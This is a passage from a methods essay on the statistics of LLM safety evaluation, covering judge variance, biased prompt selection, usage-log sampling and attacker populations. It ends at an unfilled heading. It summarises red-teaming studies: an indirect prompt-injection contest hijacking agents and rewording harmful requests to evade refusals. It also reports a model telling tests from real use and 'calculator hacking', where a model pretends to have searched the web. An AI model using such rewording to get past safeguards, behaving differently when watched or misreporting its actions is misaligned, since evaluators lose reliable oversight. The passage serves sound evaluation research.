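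The pilot is necessary because the original running example has only one wording and one judge, so it can't supply the figures of 3 and 4 points. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, makes the same point about reliability statistics. With only one judge and one set of instructions, the judge's variance component can't be estimated, and the judge's errors are mixed with differences between the responses.

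### Three judges and 141 responses

Messing's total evaluation error framework for language-model evaluations combines a G study with a D study. In one application, Messing, who is affiliated with MLCommons, used that organisation's AILuminate benchmark to measure how much judges contribute to a safety evaluation's error.

The study used 36 AILuminate prompts, three from each of the 12 hazard categories. Four models answered them (GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1), and Messing dropped three refusals, leaving 141 responses. Three judge models then classified each response as safe or unsafe, eight times for every combination of five wordings of the judging instructions and three temperatures. The resulting 50,760 verdicts cost about $12. In this study, the factor called "prompt" is the wording of the judge's instructions, and an "item" is a model's response rather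 than an AILuminate prompt.

The judges classified 94% of responses as safe and agreed unanimously on most of them. The interaction of item and judge accounted for 43.9% of the variance, more than any other source. Wording and temperature accounted for less than 5% each. The judges disagreed mainly about particular responses, for example about whether a refusal was adequate. Leaving out each judge in turn gave interaction shares between 33% and 45%, so no single judge was responsible for the large share.

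Messing treats the low figure for wording as a lower bound because a language model wrote the wordings as paraphrases of one instruction. Instructions written by different people would probably vary more. Wording also has less effect when few of the responses are borderline cases. These two points may explain why the figure seems to conflict with Zhang's experiment, in which rewording the judge's instructions could nearly triple DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses.

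Messing then projected the standard error of 360 possible designs, using 141 responses, one wording and one judge as the baseline. Using three wordings and three judges cut the standard error by 49% but required nine times as many verdicts. The full set of five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions cut it by only another 3% and required 120 times as many verdicts as the baseline. Without any more verdicts than the baseline, using fewer responses and more judges lowered the standard error by 9%. These comparisons count only verdicts. Including the work of writing new requests and generating new responses would strengthen the case for extra judges.

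In the same study, an ordinary 95% interval for the safety data, based only on the spread between items, had 80% coverage, while an interval from the full framework had 93%. For ratings of political ideology on a five-point scale, coverage was 49% and 93%. In separate simulations, a pilot identified the most effective improvement to an evaluation 98% of the time when the statistical model was correct, and the projected errors were off by at most 9% when Messing violated the model's assumptions in five ways. These are good results for the method, but a simulation has to assume how judges and wordings vary, so it can't establish that the three real judges resemble a random draw.

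The 141 responses also come from only 36 requests, so they provide less information about new requests than responses to 141 different requests would. If one request is especially provocative, several models may fail on it. Messing's published equations have a term for each response but none for the request behind it, so the item part of the standard error is probably too small for a claim about other requests. The 94% is also an average over four models and may not be the rate for any one of them. The study is better evidence about how judges disagree than about how safe any of the models is.

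The size of the main result also depends on the scale of measurement. On the log-odds scale of a logistic regression, the interaction between item and judge accounts for 87% of the variance instead of 44%. Messing reports that the order of the components stays the same, but warns against applying the percentages to evaluations with a different rate of unsafe responses.

### Are the judges a sample?

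Messing classifies models as fixed because researchers choose them and there is no meaningful population to sample them from. In the safety study, the "models" in the equations are the judges. If the three judges are fixed, the estimand is the average rate those three would give, and differences in their strictness add no error. Similarly, the choice of hazard categories added no error when the evaluator tested all 12.

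It is less clear how Messing handles those differences in practice. Messing writes that a projection averaging over several models includes a term for these differences, but the formula for such a projection includes only the models' interactions with items and wordings. For a claim about judges in general, the formula would also need σ_j²/M, the variance in strictness divided by the number of judges, as given earlier.

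Leaving that term out can also affect the advice to evaluators. Messing projects that doubling the items would cut the variance by 38.7%, more than any other improvement. If that projection follows the published formula, the percentage would be smaller for a claim about judges in general, because adding items doesn't reduce the differences in strictness between judges.

Whether an interval should allow for differences in judges' strictness depends on the claim it supports. With three wordings and three judges, the running example has a standard error of 3.4 points if the judges are a sample. If they are a fixed panel, the judge term disappears and the standard error is 2.5 points. The maintainers of a benchmark that always uses the same official panel can report the smaller figure for the score that panel would give. A regulator who wants to know how often the assistant is unsafe, and would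 accept any competent judge's verdict, needs the larger one. An evaluator who reports the smaller figure should name the panel, since readers could easily assume the figure applies to judges in general.

Zhu and colleagues state their choice explicitly. They define the correct score as the average from a panel of K_tot judges and suppose that the evaluator draws K of them at random. The judges then contribute

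(σ_γ²/K) × (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1)

to the variance of the average, where σ_γ² is the variance of the judges' average leniency within the panel. This is the finite-population formula for hazard categories again, with K_tot instead of K_tot − 1 as the divisor in the definition of the variance. Suppose the panel has five judges and the standard deviation between them, calculated in the usual way with a divisor of four, is 4 points. Drawing three of the five contributes 1.5 points to the standard error. Drawing three from an unlimited population with the same standard deviation would contribute 2.3.

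Treating the judges as a sample also requires estimating how much judges vary, and three judges provide even less information about this than the four hazard categories did. If the three judges' rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% interval for the population's standard deviation runs from about 2 to 25 points, under the same assumptions as before.

Messing's checks show how much the choice of three judges can matter. The interaction of item and judge made up 23.8% of the variance with the original judges, who included a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It made up 28.3% with three open-weight models, and 60.6% with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These are shares of different totals, so the strongest judges didn't necessarily disagree more in absolute terms. But an evaluator who used only one of these panels could not have known what results the other two would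 give.

### Measuring systems instead of items

Messing's safety study pooled the responses of four models and estimated one average. A developer usually wants to know whether one system is better than another, and the choice of judge affects that comparison differently from how it affects an average. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applies generalizability theory with the system as the thing being measured, just as the person is in Brennan's writing test.

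When two systems answer the same items and have the same judges, the effects of a difficult item or a strict judge cancel out in the comparison, as in a counterbalanced experiment. The error in a system's position relative to the others comes only from interactions that involve the system:

σ_si²/N + σ_sj²/M + σ_sij²/(NM) + σ_e²/(NMR)

Here σ_si² measures how much some items suit particular systems, and σ_sj² measures how much some judges favour particular systems. σ_sij² measures judges' preferences for systems that appear only on certain items, σ_e² is the variation between repeated verdicts, and R is the number of repetitions. The variance of the difference between two systems is twice this total. Again one term, σ_sj², is not divided by N, so if the only judge favours one system's style, adding items won't correct for it.

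Suppose two assistants answer the same harmful requests, and the judges' strictness has a standard deviation of 4 points, as before. These differences in strictness cancel when the assistants are compared. But suppose each judge is also more lenient with some assistants than with others, with a standard deviation of 1 point. With one judge, this contributes √2 × 1, or 1.4 points, to the standard error of the difference, however many requests the evaluator sends, so a gap of 2 points could never be significant. With three judges, the contribution falls to 0.8 points, and a gap of 2 points could be significant if there were enough requests.

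Claiming that an assistant's unsafe-response rate is below a release threshold of 12% means comparing one rate with a fixed number, so no errors cancel out and the judge's strictness fully affects the result. Brennan calls the error in this case absolute error and the error in a comparison between assistants relative error. Anand notes that the formula for systems covers only relative error and is unsuitable for comparing a score with an external standard. A safety evaluation that ranks several assistants and also checks each one against a threshold therefore needs two standard errors for each assistant, and the one for the threshold will usually be larger.

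Anand estimated these components from about 350,000 judgments of general response quality. The 42 systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges each scored most responses three times, on a scale from 0 to 5. The items came from MT-Bench and two similar benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, plus a set of items Anand had selected because systems performed differently on them.

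The main result is a limit on reliability, meaning the share of the variance in systems' average scores that reflects real differences between systems. Let σ_s² be the variance of those real differences. As the number of items grows, the reliability of scores from a single judge approaches

σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

and can't exceed it. On MT-Bench, this ceiling was 0.60 for the population represented by all nine judges. For the six current models among them, it was 0.798, just below the conventional standard of 0.8. By these estimates, no number of items would be enough to reach the standard with one judge, but five of the current judges would reach it with 30 items.

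The formula for the ceiling follows from algebra, but the ceiling's value is uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.798 runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so a single current judge might well be able to reach 0.8. The ceiling also depends heavily on the scoring method. When Anand replaced the general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, the ceiling for a matched set of systems, items and judges rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed with 30 items fell from 18 to 3. When judges instead chose the better of two responses, the ceiling was 0.986. However, a system won these comparisons 8.6 percentage points more often if its response came first, so an evaluator using this method has to show each pair in both orders.

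Choosing the better of two responses would suit a comparison of two assistants' safety, but it can't produce an unsafe-response rate, since both responses in a pair might be unsafe. Anand's figures also come from quality ratings, not safe-or-unsafe verdicts, so an evaluator would have to measure σ_sj² again for a safety task.

Many published improvements are smaller than these methods can detect. Anand estimates that with one judge and all 80 MT-Bench items, the smallest difference detectable at the 95% level is 0.54 points on the 0-to-5 scale. The 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand found in published papers were all smaller than this, with a median of 0.17 points. Some may still be real, and the threshold assumes the general rubric and all nine judges, but a single judge's scores would be weak evidence for differences that small.

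### Reliability depends on what the judges score

A reliability coefficient depends on how much the systems differ as well as on the judge. If an evaluator removes the weakest systems from a comparison, σ_s² falls and so does the reliability, even though the judges are no less accurate. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the systems' share of the variance fell from 4.5% to 2.8% on MT-Bench and from 16.6% to 1.9% on the specially selected items.

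Zhu's study of classical reliability statistics found a similar problem with judges of individual responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against lists of ten points, and 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. A safety evaluator who reports a judge reliability of 0.5 may therefore be describing the set of responses rather than the judge. A standard error in percentage points is more useful, because readers can compare it with a threshold or with the gap between two systems.

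### Errors that all the judges share

Variance components measure disagreement. If every judge makes the same mistake, the judge component is small and averaging over more judges doesn't correct the mistake.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found a large shared error in a task far from safety. They had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned. The models agreed with each other more than with the observers. The choice of model and prompting method reliably accounted for only 15% of the error measured against pupils' learning, and combining the models' ratings, for instance by keeping only unanimous ones, made them match pupils' learning less well. The 15% may not apply to safety judges, because estimates of a teacher's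 effect are noisy and lesson transcripts are rare in training data, but the result shows that a panel can agree closely and still be wrong.

Averaging may still help somewhat. Messing found that a single choice of judge, wording and temperature matched the majority view of nine human raters 76.3% of the time on average, while averaging over judges and temperatures matched it 80% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Anand expanded the design from ten items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with a panel of experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

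To detect a shared error, an evaluator needs some responses with trustworthy labels, usually from human experts. Zhu's experiment measured the judge's errors against verdicts known by construction to be correct. The judge accepted 10.4% of points that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. If every judge in a safety evaluation similarly missed one unsafe response in ten and never flagged a safe one, an assistant with a true unsafe-response rate of 11.1% would score 10% with all of them, and the estimated variance between judges would be close to zero.

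## When the tested conditions were not drawn at random

A standard error can describe untested requests, wordings or judges only if they differ from the tested ones only by chance. Random sampling would ensure this, but evaluators rarely sample at random and usually have no list to draw from. They write requests that seem likely to cause trouble, keep the ones that do, and use whichever judge is available. Whatever made them choose those conditions may also affect the results.

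### Bear and Phillips's objection

Yarkoni wanted psychologists to add random effects for stimuli and other neglected factors. Bear and Phillips replied in a commentary that random effects are both inappropriate and insufficient for many common experiments, because the variation between stimuli is systematic. Experimenters tend to choose stimuli they expect to show the effect. A random effect treats these as draws from all the stimuli the experimenters could have used, so the analyst mistakes the average and variance of a favourable subset for those of the whole population.

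An earlier experiment shows how an expectation can get into test materials. Strickland and Suben (2012), in *Experimenter Philosophy*, recruited Yale undergraduates as experimenters and gave them opposite hypotheses about how people talk about groups such as companies. One was that people more readily attribute intentions than feelings to a group, and the other was the reverse. The students wrote sentences to test their hypothesis, and online participants rated how natural the sentences sounded. The ratings tended to favour the hypothesis the students had been given. The students never met the participants, so the bias must have come from the sentences.

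Coleman's two experimenters had each drawn their words at random, so their disagreement about nouns and verbs was due to chance, and a larger sample of words would have resolved it. More sentences from the same students would not have resolved the disagreement between the groups, because each group's sentences vary around an average that is already biased in one direction. The same could happen if one team of evaluators hopes to show that an assistant is ready for release and another hopes to show that it is dangerous.

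### What selection does to an interval

Bear and Phillips used the normal distribution to show how much selecting stimuli can reduce variance. If an experimenter keeps only the stimuli in the upper half of the distribution, 36% of the variance remains. If the experimenter drops only those more than one standard deviation below the mean, 63% remains.

Both numbers follow from the formulas for a truncated normal distribution. Let z be a level's effect, in standard deviations from the population mean, and suppose the experimenter keeps only levels with z above a cut-off a.

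1. Let φ(z) be the height of the normal curve at z. Its slope is −zφ(z), so the integral of zφ(z) from a upwards is φ(a).
2. Dividing by the share of levels above the cut-off gives the mean of the kept levels. Call this λ.
3. Integrating z²φ(z) by parts and dividing by the same share gives the mean square of the kept levels, 1 + aλ.
4. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean, or 1 + aλ − λ².

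For the upper half, a is 0, φ(0) is 0.399 and the share kept is 0.5, so λ is 0.798 and the variance is 1 − 0.637, or 0.363. For the milder cut, a is −1, φ(−1) is 0.242 and the share kept is 0.841, so λ is 0.288 and the variance is 1 − 0.288 − 0.083, or 0.63.

Suppose an assistant's unsafe-response rate averages 10% over all sets of instructions, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between sets. An evaluator tests 20 sets, using so many requests for each that the only uncertainty comes from which sets were chosen, and correctly treats the instructions as a random factor.

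| How the evaluator chose the 20 sets | Expected result | Standard deviation between sets | 95% interval | Coverage of the true 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.0% | 3.0 points | ± 1.3 | 95% |
| Dropped any more than one standard deviation below the mean | 10.9% | 2.4 points | ± 1.0 | 63% |
| Kept only those above the mean | 12.4% | 1.8 points | ± 0.8 | Almost 0% |
| Kept only those the evaluator guessed were above the mean | 11.2% | 2.8 points | ± 1.2 | 50% |

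The shift in the average lowers coverage more than the loss of variance does. Restoring the full width of 1.3 points would raise coverage only from 63% to 80% in the second row and would leave it below 1% in the third. Testing more sets lowers coverage further, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. With 100 sets, coverage in the second row falls to about 5%.

The last row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the evaluator's guesses and the true effects, which is more realistic because nobody knows the effect of a set of instructions before testing it. The shift is half as large as in the third row, but the loss of variance is only a quarter as large. The spread of the results looks almost as wide as usual, so an analyst who checked it would find no sign of selection, even though half of such intervals miss the true rate.

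### Prompts on which an earlier model failed

Developers often select test prompts because an earlier model failed on them. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4, the main tests of disallowed content were built around cases where existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. OpenAI repeats this description in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". This choice was reasonable because OpenAI's recent models performed almost perfectly on an older set of tests, which OpenAI said no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety.

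The measured rate is obviously too high for ordinary use. A less obvious bias affects comparisons between models. Suppose an evaluator sends a large collection of requests to an old model, once each, and keeps the ones that get an unsafe response. A request with failure probability p has a probability p of being kept, so the average failure probability among the kept requests is the mean of p² divided by the mean of p. With the μ and B of the running example, this is

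μ + B/μ = 0.10 + 0.06/0.10 = 70%.

The old model failed on all of these requests the first time, but would fail on only 70% if the evaluator sent them again, because some of the original failures happened by chance.

Suppose a new model has the same μ and B as the old one, so it is exactly as safe overall, and the two models' failure probabilities have a correlation of 0.5. The new model's expected failure rate on the kept requests is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06/0.10, or 40%. It appears much safer than the old model only because the test set contains the old model's weak points and omits many of the new model's.

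Selection can raise or lower the variance. Suppose each model's failure probability on any request is either 70% or zero. The old model then has a 70% failure probability on all the kept requests, so its B falls from 0.06 to zero. The new model has a 70% failure probability on 57% of them and zero on the rest, so its B doubles to 0.12. Selection narrows the spread when it truncates a normal distribution, but it may not when failure rates cluster near zero.

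In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published a direct test of this kind of selection, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They compared the company's difficult prompts with a uniform sample of ChatGPT conversations. For each sampled conversation, they kept everything up to one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next response. They checked how often each method correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. In the 13 comparable cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the sampled conversations predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the difficult prompts did so seven times, about what chance would give.

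Thirteen cases from a few releases are a small sample, and the researchers were testing their own method. The experiment also doesn't establish why the difficult prompts did badly. Still, if a test set of earlier failures can't reliably show even the direction of a change in use, a developer shouldn't rely on it alone to claim that a new model is safer.

Some evaluators also select items for how well they separate models. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) describes a pipeline for testing models that read both images and text, and lists separability, harmfulness and diversity as its three criteria for choosing items. Choosing for harmfulness raises the unsafe-response rate, and choosing for separability exaggerates the differences between models. The exaggeration may not carry over to other models. For example, Anand's selected items lost their advantage over MT-Bench when the comparison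 was limited to current frontier models.

### Taxonomies, duplicates and training

An evaluator who works from a taxonomy of hazards writes a set number of prompts for each category. SALAD-Bench, which emphasises this kind of fine-grained coverage, supplied 21,318 prompts to the comparison of five test suites in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026). The method ensures that rare hazards get tested, but the average failure rate then depends on how finely the taxonomy is divided. That average will be too high for ordinary harmful requests if the assistant handles the rarer hazards worse, and too low if it handles them better.

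With fixed quotas, the ordinary formula gives an interval that is slightly too wide for a claim about the listed categories, because every repetition would use the same mix of categories. The correction is small, since differences between categories make up only 6% of B at the earlier standard deviation of 6 points. For a claim about hazards in general, the interval is too narrow, because it doesn't account for hazards missing from the list.

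Near-duplicates make the interval too narrow even if they leave the average unchanged. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured the similarity of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% were near-identical to at least one other prompt. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from the GSM8K maths benchmark. In HarmBench, another widely used set, only 16% of prompts were duplicated at 0.85.

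Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, a data vendor that may benefit from doubts about free datasets. But other researchers had already noticed the repetition. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) followed several earlier studies in using only 50 distinct AdvBench prompts. If the other 470 add no information, the ordinary standard error for the full set is too small by a factor of √(520/50), or 3.2. The true factor depends on whether similar prompts get similar verdicts, which you can't tell by comparing their texts.

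Duplicates also give extra weight to whatever they repeat. Golchin and Wetter found that the two datasets rely heavily on overtly sinister phrases that real attackers would probably avoid. When a language model rewrote the requests to remove those phrases but keep the intent, ten models gave unsafe responses far more often. The original requests therefore probably make assistants look safer than they would be against someone who chooses words carefully.

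Training can make a test set unrepresentative after it is published. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that the most widely used jailbreak benchmarks release their prompts openly, and cites a finding that most public benchmarks have "near-zero longevity". Suppose a developer trains an assistant to refuse 100 of the 200 requests in the running example, which lowers its failure rate on them from 10% to 1%. The measured rate over all 200 drops to 5.5%, but the rate for new requests may still be close to 10%. The variance usually falls too, because more scores are near zero, so the interval around this misleadingly low rate is also narrower.

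### Whether random effects are still worth using

Exchangeability is a judgement about what an analyst knows, so it doesn't require random sampling. If nothing distinguishes the tested requests from the untested ones, it doesn't matter that a person chose which to test. Gelman, in a blog post on Yarkoni's article, *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, recommends treating even a single experiment as one of many potential studies, whose average and effect depend on the conditions and the participants. The analyst can include known differences, such as hazard category, in the statistical model. A safety evaluator could record whether each prompt came from a writer, a usage log or an earlier model's failures, and assume exchangeability only among prompts from the same source.

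This works if the test set contains prompts from several sources. If every prompt came from an earlier model's failures, the evaluator cannot estimate the effect of the source, just as Yarkoni could not estimate the effect of the video when there was only one.

The judgement can also be plainly wrong. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and asked whether each was real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of standard tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Some of those tests were maths and coding benchmarks with an obvious exam format, and a request that looks like a test won't necessarily get a different response. Even so, anyone who assumes that test items like these are exchangeable with users' messages ignores differences that a model can detect.

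Another defence of random effects is that leaving them out is worse. Yarkoni already accepted that fixed and random factors are idealisations. In the example with 20 sets of instructions, an interval that ignored the variation between sets would have almost no width and would nearly always miss 10%. Including the variation raises coverage to 63% when the selection is mild. When the evaluator keeps only the upper half, both analyses almost always miss. So Bear and Phillips are right that a random effect can't correct a biased selection, but dropping it wouldn't help.

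The evaluator can also restrict the claim to levels that the same process would produce. In the example of earlier failures, suppose the evaluator keeps 200 requests, runs each ten times on the new model, and finds a failure rate of 40%, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 45%. This estimate is sound for other requests on which the old model failed, and it helps a developer who wants to know how many old problems remain. It is much less useful to a regulator, because users' requests are not limited to those on which the old model failed.

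### Drawing from usage logs

To draw conditions at random, an evaluator needs a sampling frame, a list that covers the target population. For an assistant already in use, the best frame is usually a log of its conversations. The evaluator doesn't influence what people ask in those conversations, but the log may not cover everyone the claim is about.

The researchers at OpenAI used conversations only from ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, Enterprise customers, API use and any conversation with an attached file. Applying a rate from this log to a bank's own application, for example, requires a further assumption. Usage also changes over time. For the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this.

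The log-based predictions for GPT-5.4 were closer to the real rates than those from difficult prompts in six of nine categories. But overall they were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 incidents per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the live product, which random sampling of conversations can't fix.

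Outside researchers usually can't see a company's logs, but a possible substitute is WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent OpenAI models respond to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with rates in real use. In the main study, predictions from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with agents, which work through tasks using tools. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to tell whether a rate is 10% or 12%.

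Sampling from a log also changes what the failure rate measures. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful request and 10% of those requests get an unsafe response, the rate is 10 per 100,000 conversations. To estimate the 10%, the evaluator has to identify the harmful requests in the log, probably with another model, and any that the model misses are excluded from the population. The rarest failures may not appear in the log. With 100,000 conversations, an evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure only if the true rate is about 3 per 100,000 or higher.

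### Reweighting to the expected mix

An evaluator who knows how often each kind of request occurs in use can weight the results accordingly, as in the earlier examples of temperature and language. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of requests about fraud, self-harm and weapons, with unsafe-response rates of 6%, 10% and 40%. If these topics make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the harmful requests in use, reweighting lowers the average unsafe-response rate from 18.7% to 10.6%.

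Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it gives the few requests about fraud a large weight. If requests vary equally within each category, 200 requests in equal groups are about as informative as 145 in the right proportions. The evaluator also has to assume that the requests in each category resemble those that users send, because weights correct only the balance between categories such as fraud and weapons. They can't correct for the fact that all the requests about fraud are phrased bluntly.

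For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest a deliberate version of this method, in which the evaluator oversamples conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then corrects for the bias. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of conversations as risky, and the model fails in 2% of those and in 1 in 100,000 of the others. The overall failure rate is then about 21 per 100,000. A uniform sample of 20,000 conversations estimates this rate with a standard error of about 10 per 100,000. If the evaluator instead samples 10,000 flagged and 10,000 unflagged conversations and weights the two groups by 0.01 and 0.99, the standard error falls to about 3.4 per 100,000.

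The correction works because the evaluator knows every conversation's chance of selection and that chance is never zero. A test set made up only of earlier failures meets neither requirement. Requests that the old model handled safely had no chance of staying in the set, so weighting cannot account for the new model's failures on them.

### Blind authors, opposing teams and held-out requests

If no suitable log exists, as with a new product, someone has to write the requests. Strickland and Suben's experiment suggests keeping the writers blind to the hypothesis. They would get a description of the intended users and hazards, but wouldn't know which assistant the evaluator hopes will do better or see any responses while writing. Someone else would have to write that description and run the tests. This prevents the writers from steering the result towards a known expectation, though ten blind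 writers from the same office may still produce similar requests.

Evaluators can also use expectations deliberately by having two teams write requests from the same description, one expecting the assistant to pass and the other expecting it to fail. Suppose each team writes 100 requests, and the unsafe-response rates are 7% and 15%. With B at 0.06 and W at 0.03 for both teams and ten runs of each request, the difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so 8 points is more than chance would usually produce. The true rate could be anywhere between the two, or outside them. But if the release threshold is 12%, the evaluators have learned that the release decision depends on which team writes the requests.

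Selection can also happen after the prompts are written, when someone removes similar ones to save money. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) proposes a method for doing this. It warns that a person could adjust the method's settings afterwards to favour a particular model, and recommends publishing them before any testing. Aggressive pruning can also remove rare cases that matter for safety. In a random sample from a log, how often a prompt repeats reflects how often people use it, so removing duplicates would bias the estimated rate. It is better to keep them and use a clustered standard error if they come from the same users.

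Held-out requests let an evaluator check whether a result extends beyond the material that shaped the system, but what the check shows depends on which requests are held out. *Chain of Risk* (2026) pooled prompts from seven datasets, removed near-duplicates and set aside 2,000 prompts for testing. These test generalisation to new prompts from the same seven sources. For a harder test, the paper used four other datasets, including AdvBench. Even these were not fully independent of the original seven, because two of those, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, are derived from AdvBench and HarmBench, according to Golchin and Wetter.

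An evaluator could measure the effect of training on public prompts by writing 400 requests, publishing a random 200 and keeping the rest secret. At first the two halves differ only by chance, even if the 400 requests are unrepresentative. If a later model fails on 4% of the published half and 10% of the secret half, the standard error of the difference is at most about 2.5 points, and training on the published requests is the likely explanation. The secret half stays useful only while the developer can't see it, and sending the requests through the developer's servers may reveal them.

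## Generalising to unseen attackers

The running example has no attacker, so its 10% unsafe-response rate is weak evidence about people who try again after a refusal. To learn about them, an evaluator can recruit human testers or run automated attack programs. Attacker then becomes a factor, with each tester or program as a level. It is a random factor if the claim is about whoever attacks the assistant after release.

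### More attempts or more attackers

Suppose attacker i succeeds on any one attempt with probability a_i. Attempts are nested in attackers. Let A be the variance of a_i between attackers, and W the average of a_i(1 − a_i), the variance of single attempts by the same attacker. With k attackers making m attempts each, the mean success rate has a variance of

A/k + W/(km)

This is the earlier formula for requests and runs, with attackers in place of requests. It assumes that every attempt uses a different request. If all the attackers work on the same few requests, the choice of requests adds a term that more attackers can't reduce.

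Suppose attackers succeed on 10% of attempts on average, and their success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance between attackers, A, is then 0.01, and the average variance between attempts by the same attacker, W, is 0.08.

| Attackers | Attempts by each | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 2.3 points |
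| 100 | 2 | 200 | 2.2 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.9 points |

Twenty attackers with unlimited attempts would still have a standard error of 2.2 points, no better than 100 attackers with two attempts each.

Published red-teaming exercises often have few attackers. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 testers made 82 attempts to elicit harmful behaviour from a language model, and 52 (63%) succeeded. Treating the attempts as independent gives a standard error of 5.3 points. If the outcomes of attempts by the same tester had a correlation of 0.25, the clustered standard error would be 7.1 points. The increase is modest because each tester made only about four attempts.

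Ignoring who made each attempt can greatly understate the uncertainty in a public contest's results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a competition in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents by placing instructions in material the agents would read. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, about 585 per person, and 8,648 succeeded. For agents that use tools, the paper gives a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow implies about 90,000 independent attempts, so the calculation apparently ignored who made them. With 585 attempts per person, even a correlation of 0.02 between the same person's attempts would make the true standard error 3.6 times the one calculated by assuming independence.

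Unequal effort makes the problem worse. If attacker i makes a share w_i of all attempts, A/k becomes A × Σw_i². If 20 of the 464 participants made 80% of the attempts, the contest would be about as informative about other attackers as one with 31 equally active participants. Dziemian and colleagues don't report each participant's share of attempts, but they warn that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

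The contest gives better evidence about which models are harder to attack. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, and the organisers hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant. If the same people attacked several models, differences in their skill partly cancel out when the models are compared.

### The average, the share and the best

An evaluator might want to know any of three things about a population of attackers:

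- the **average attacker's success rate**, which is the mean of a_i
- the **share of attackers who ever succeed**, which for m attempts is the mean of 1 − (1 − a_i)^m
- the **best attacker's success rate**, which is the largest a_i in the population.

A company that wants to predict the number of unsafe responses needs the average success rate across attackers. To predict how many people will get at least one unsafe response, the share of attackers who succeed is more useful. If a single success could be catastrophic, as with instructions for a weapon, the success rate of the best attacker matters most. Three invented populations of attackers with the same average show how much the other two measures can differ.

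| Population of attackers | Average success rate | Share who succeed within ten attempts | Best attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone succeeds on 10% of attempts | 10% | 65% | 10% |
| One in eight succeeds on 80% of attempts, the rest never | 10% | 12.5% | 80% |
| One in 100 always succeeds, the rest succeed on 9.1% of attempts | 10% | 62% | 100% |

A random effect for attackers suits the average and the share because both are means over the population. A random sample estimates a mean with an error the analyst can calculate. But the best attacker's success rate depends on one extreme person, whom the sample probably doesn't include. In the last population, a random sample of 20 attackers would contain only ordinary ones 82% of the time, and their results would look much like those from the first population.

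A mixed model can estimate the best attacker's success rate, but the estimate depends largely on the assumed distribution. Suppose the log-odds of success for 20 attackers have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1. If the population is normal, the best of 10,000 attackers should be about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, with a success rate of 70%. But with only 20 attackers, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is about 0.76 to 1.46, which gives the best attacker a success rate anywhere from 48% to 93%. That range still assumes a normal distribution, and data from 20 attackers can't show whether that assumption holds for the top one in 10,000.

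The evaluator also can't simply report the best result in the sample. If 20 attackers each have a true success rate of 10% and make ten attempts, there is a 77% chance that at least one of them will succeed three times or more. The top score therefore tends to overstate the true success rate of the attacker who achieved it, yet it may still be far below what the best untested attacker could achieve.

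The share of attackers who succeed also depends on the task and on who counts as an attacker. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 11 challenges. About 98% of the 217 active players completed the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last. Another 287 people registered but never became active, and counting them as failed attackers would reduce the 34% to about 15%.

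### When every attacker fails

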